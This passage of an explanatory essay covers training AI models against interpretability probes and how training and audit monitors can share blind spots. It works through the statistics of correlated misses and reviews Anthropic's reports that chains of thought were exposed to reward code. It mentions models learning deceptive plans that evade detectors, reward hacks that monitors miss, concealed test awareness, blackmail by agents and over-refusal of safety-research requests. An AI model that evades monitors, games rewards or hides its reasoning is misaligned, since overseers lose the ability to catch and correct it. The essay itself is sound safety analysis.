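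Another commenter objected to Goodfire's business more than to the research. The commenter argued that investors must expect profits of more than $1.2 billion, and that it was hard to see where these would come from other than helping frontier developers train on internals. After talking to the company, Nanda thought this unlikely, because a large developer would need its own experts to use the method and could rediscover it for less than about $25 million. Nanda thought companies that fine-tune open models were more likely customers. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico in July 2026, with a reproduction of the hallucination work as a demonstration.

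Nanda's argument about price is reassuring about Goodfire's motives, but it doesn't show that the technique won't spread, because a large developer that could rediscover the method so cheaply wouldn't need to buy it from Goodfire. Nanda also thinks no frontier developer will adopt such methods without a large benefit, because their training systems are so hard to modify. A commenter replied that running a probe on sampled answers and adding its score to the reward would take a few days to implement. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", though he still thought retraining the probe during a run would be much harder.

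### A design in which the loop stays open

Steven Byrnes accepts the ban for today's language models but not for every possible AI. His 2026 essay, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, calls Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's argument "100% right" as far as it goes, but offers human compassion as a counterexample. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is too far away to see or hear. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system reads something inside the brain's learned model of the world, which makes it a kind of interpretability tool used in training.

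He thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. In his simplified model, a thought is a set of activations b on the belief side, and its appeal is

V = v·b,

where v holds the learned desires. Errors in prediction change the system that produces b, and reward changes v. An interpretability tool that reads b and feeds into the reward therefore alters what the person wants, without directly altering the beliefs that it reads. In a language model, the same weights produce both, so a reward can change the very activations that the tool depends on.

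Byrnes corrected the argument on 13 February 2026. The design doesn't directly create deceptive plans that evade the detector, but the system can still learn to prefer one it already has. Suppose the belief side already contains two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the detector. If the system happens to try the other, the reward will make that plan more common. Byrnes still considers the design worth studying, and says it may fail in other ways, as human compassion often does.

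The frozen copy in the hallucination experiment has some of the same structure. It also has the same remaining weakness, because the model can still earn a reward by writing text that the probes misjudge. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested a closer imitation, in which updates based on interpretability would change only the weights responsible for desires. But the commenter added that such weights may not exist in a language model, and nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable.

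### Training with one set of tools and testing with another

Goodfire proposes using some interpretability tools in training and reserving others for audits. Tools used in training run at every step, so they must use little compute, and Goodfire would choose SAEs, transcoders and similar methods. An audit happens once, before release, so it can use much more compute. Goodfire would audit with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and with AI agents that investigate a model over a long period.

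Goodfire calls all such solutions "currently hypothetical" and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run. It also says the proposal is limited because the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they may all fail together when that assumption is wrong. Tom McGrath, who wrote the proposal, is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can recognise a wider range of patterns.

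A flexible tool that uses a lot of compute can still make the same mistakes as one that uses little. Goodfire used labels from Gemini to train its hallucination probes. If an activation oracle also learned from Gemini's judgements, it could learn to miss the same false claims as the probes, however much compute it used.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, another online post, proposes a different safeguard. The developer keeps a copy of the model from just before training on internals, audits it, and trusts the later version no more than the audit justifies. The post adds that the developer should make the older version available on the same terms as the newer one. The audit reads activations that no interpretability signal has affected, but it can't detect faults that appear later, so it is most informative if training on internals comes last and is brief.

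### When two tools miss the same cases

Suppose the training tool and the audit tool each miss 10% of deceptive answers. Count an error as 1 if a tool misses a deceptive answer and 0 if it catches it. If m is each tool's miss rate, each error has a variance of m(1 − m), and the correlation between the errors is

ρ = (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m)).

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

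With m = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Deceptive answers that both tools miss | Share of the training tool's misses that the audit tool also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters more for an audit. Training acts mainly on the deception that the training tool catches, so the deception that remains is mostly what the tool missed, as with harmful texts that get past a data filter. At a correlation of 0.5, an audit tool that catches 90% of all deceptive answers catches only 45% of the ones the training tool missed.

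Correlated errors can also make the audit tool worse without anyone training against it. At a correlation of 0.5, it misses 55% of the answers that the training tool misses and 5% of those that the training tool catches. Before training, its miss rate is

0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%.

Suppose the trained model deceives less often, but the training tool misses half of the deceptive answers that remain. If the other rates stay the same, the audit tool's miss rate becomes

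0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 5% = 30%.

With independent errors it would have stayed at 10%.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* distinguishes two ways tools can be correlated: they may have the same blind spots, or they may get worse together when a developer optimises against one of them. The calculation shows that shared blind spots are enough to make two tools get worse together, even if the model's representations don't change.

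The correlation between two tools' misses can look moderate even when the audit tool misses every case that the training tool misses. For example, if the training tool misses 10% of cases, and the audit tool misses those plus another 20% of all cases, the correlation is only about 0.51. Developers should therefore report the share of the training tool's misses that the audit tool also misses, along with any correlation.

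### Why probes share errors

Two probes on the same layer read the same activations. If the model doesn't compute that an answer is deceptive until a later layer, neither probe can detect it. If the information is there but not along any single direction, every linear probe on that layer will have trouble detecting it. Probes on different layers avoid some of these problems, but each layer builds on the one before and carries much of the same information.

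Two probes trained on the same labels learn the same labelling mistakes, even if one uses activations from layer 10 and the other from layer 30. Shared training text has a similar effect. For example, two probes trained only on English text may both fail on Amharic text.

Developers sometimes check whether two probes differ by comparing their directions, as Wehner and Fritz did with their toxicity probes. But probes that point in different directions can still give nearly identical scores. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1. One probe adds them, with w = (1, 1), and the other subtracts the second from the first, with w = (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, but the correlation between the scores is

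(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98,

because the first number dominates both.

Comparing two probes' scores over a whole dataset can make their blind spots seem to overlap more than they do. If both probes are accurate, their scores will be strongly correlated simply because both score deceptive answers higher than honest ones. To find shared blind spots, the developer has to look only at the deceptive answers and check whether the probes tend to miss the same ones.

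### Measuring the overlap before and after training

Before training, the developer needs a set of deceptive answers that neither tool learned from, with labels that depend on neither tool. The developer sets both thresholds and runs both tools on these answers. Of the answers that the training tool misses, the developer counts how many the audit tool also misses.

Estimating what share of the training tool's misses the audit tool also misses takes many examples. With 200 deceptive answers and a miss rate of 10%, the training tool misses only 20. If the audit tool also misses 11 of those, the estimate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77%. With 1,000 deceptive answers, the training tool misses 100, and if the audit tool also misses 55 of those, the interval narrows to about 45% to 65%.

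To save money, a developer might label only the answers that at least one tool flags. That can't work, because the answers that both tools miss never enter the sample. Nor can the developer safely estimate their number from how often the tools agree. Suppose there are 1,000 deceptive answers, each tool catches 900, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, so both tools catch 855. A standard method for estimating animal populations from two separate counts gives a total of

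900 × 900 / 855 ≈ 947.

The tools have found 945 between them, so the method implies that there are about two that neither found, when there are actually 55. The method assumes that the tools' errors are independent, which is what the developer needs to test.

After training, the developer has to repeat the count, with new labels, on the trained model's answers and on those of a model trained the same way but without the interpretability signal. Running this comparison first on a small model, with several strengths of the signal, would show whether the two tools tend to fail together as the signal gets stronger.

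Reliable labels may not exist for hidden intentions. Researchers can train a known fault into a model and see which tools find it, but *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the result can depend on how they planted the fault. The Aether researcher writes that the group is studying how different monitors' errors are correlated, and that probes may turn out to be more correlated with chain-of-thought monitors than earlier work suggests.

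### What developers say they do

In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it doesn't train against monitoring of chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions, both concerning chains of thought. First, filters that could read the chain of thought screened some of the fine-tuning data taken from earlier models. Second, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, in computer-use, office and some science and engineering tasks.

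The first exception shows that Anthropic counts filtering as a form of training against a monitor, even though the filter provides no gradient or reward. By that standard, a developer who uses SAE features to select training data is also training on interpretability.

Anthropic also says that it doesn't train directly against its audits or its training and deployment monitors, but that it sometimes acts on what they find. To limit the indirect pressure this creates, it uses the audits and monitors as a test set. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple, fixed evaluation that reproduces the problem, and test remedies against that evaluation. The data for the remedy comes from a separate source that resembles neither the evaluation nor the audits and monitors.

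For subtler faults, Anthropic says it looks for the cause before applying a remedy. When a model refused too many requests about AI safety research, staff traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing datasets that made the model more likely to refuse certain styles of prompt. They corrected the imbalance without training on safety-research requests. Remedies for blackmail by AI agents took several months. The company has deliberately left some issues alone, including whistleblowing by its models, because it hasn't analysed the causes well enough.

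The update also reports that, in a test, a key component of the monitoring used during reinforcement learning detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough for them to count as a severe issue. Some of the hacks it failed to detect reliably involved completing only the part of a task that would be graded, and a second monitor reading the same transcripts might easily miss these too. In a partly redacted section on overfitting to evaluations, Anthropic judges the risk low but gives no figures for how often its monitors and audits miss the same cases.

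Anthropic uses model internals in audits. Its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, interpretability tools found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, though the model did not write this down. An auditor who read only the text would have missed this suspicion, which is a practical reason to keep such tools out of training.

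A policy also depends on engineers carrying it out. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that the 8% error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a separate error exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that at least one of the 100 is faulty is more than 99.9%. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, the chance is below 1%.

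Redwood's other suggestion would suit rare errors better because a program can run it on a large scale. The program changes only the chain of thought in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. A developer could test a held-out probe similarly, by altering its score and checking that this doesn't affect any reward, data filter or loss. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on chains of thought, and praises the company for disclosing the errors.

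According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, disclosed further exposure of chains of thought to grading. The company rated the risk from misalignment as low, one step above the "very low" that its main argument supported, because uncertainty had increased. Mowshowitz was more worried than Anthropic about Goodhart effects. He worried that a company that knows what it will measure tends to manage the measurement, even if it never trains on it directly. He noted that Claude's review of the report, which Anthropic included, raised the same concern.
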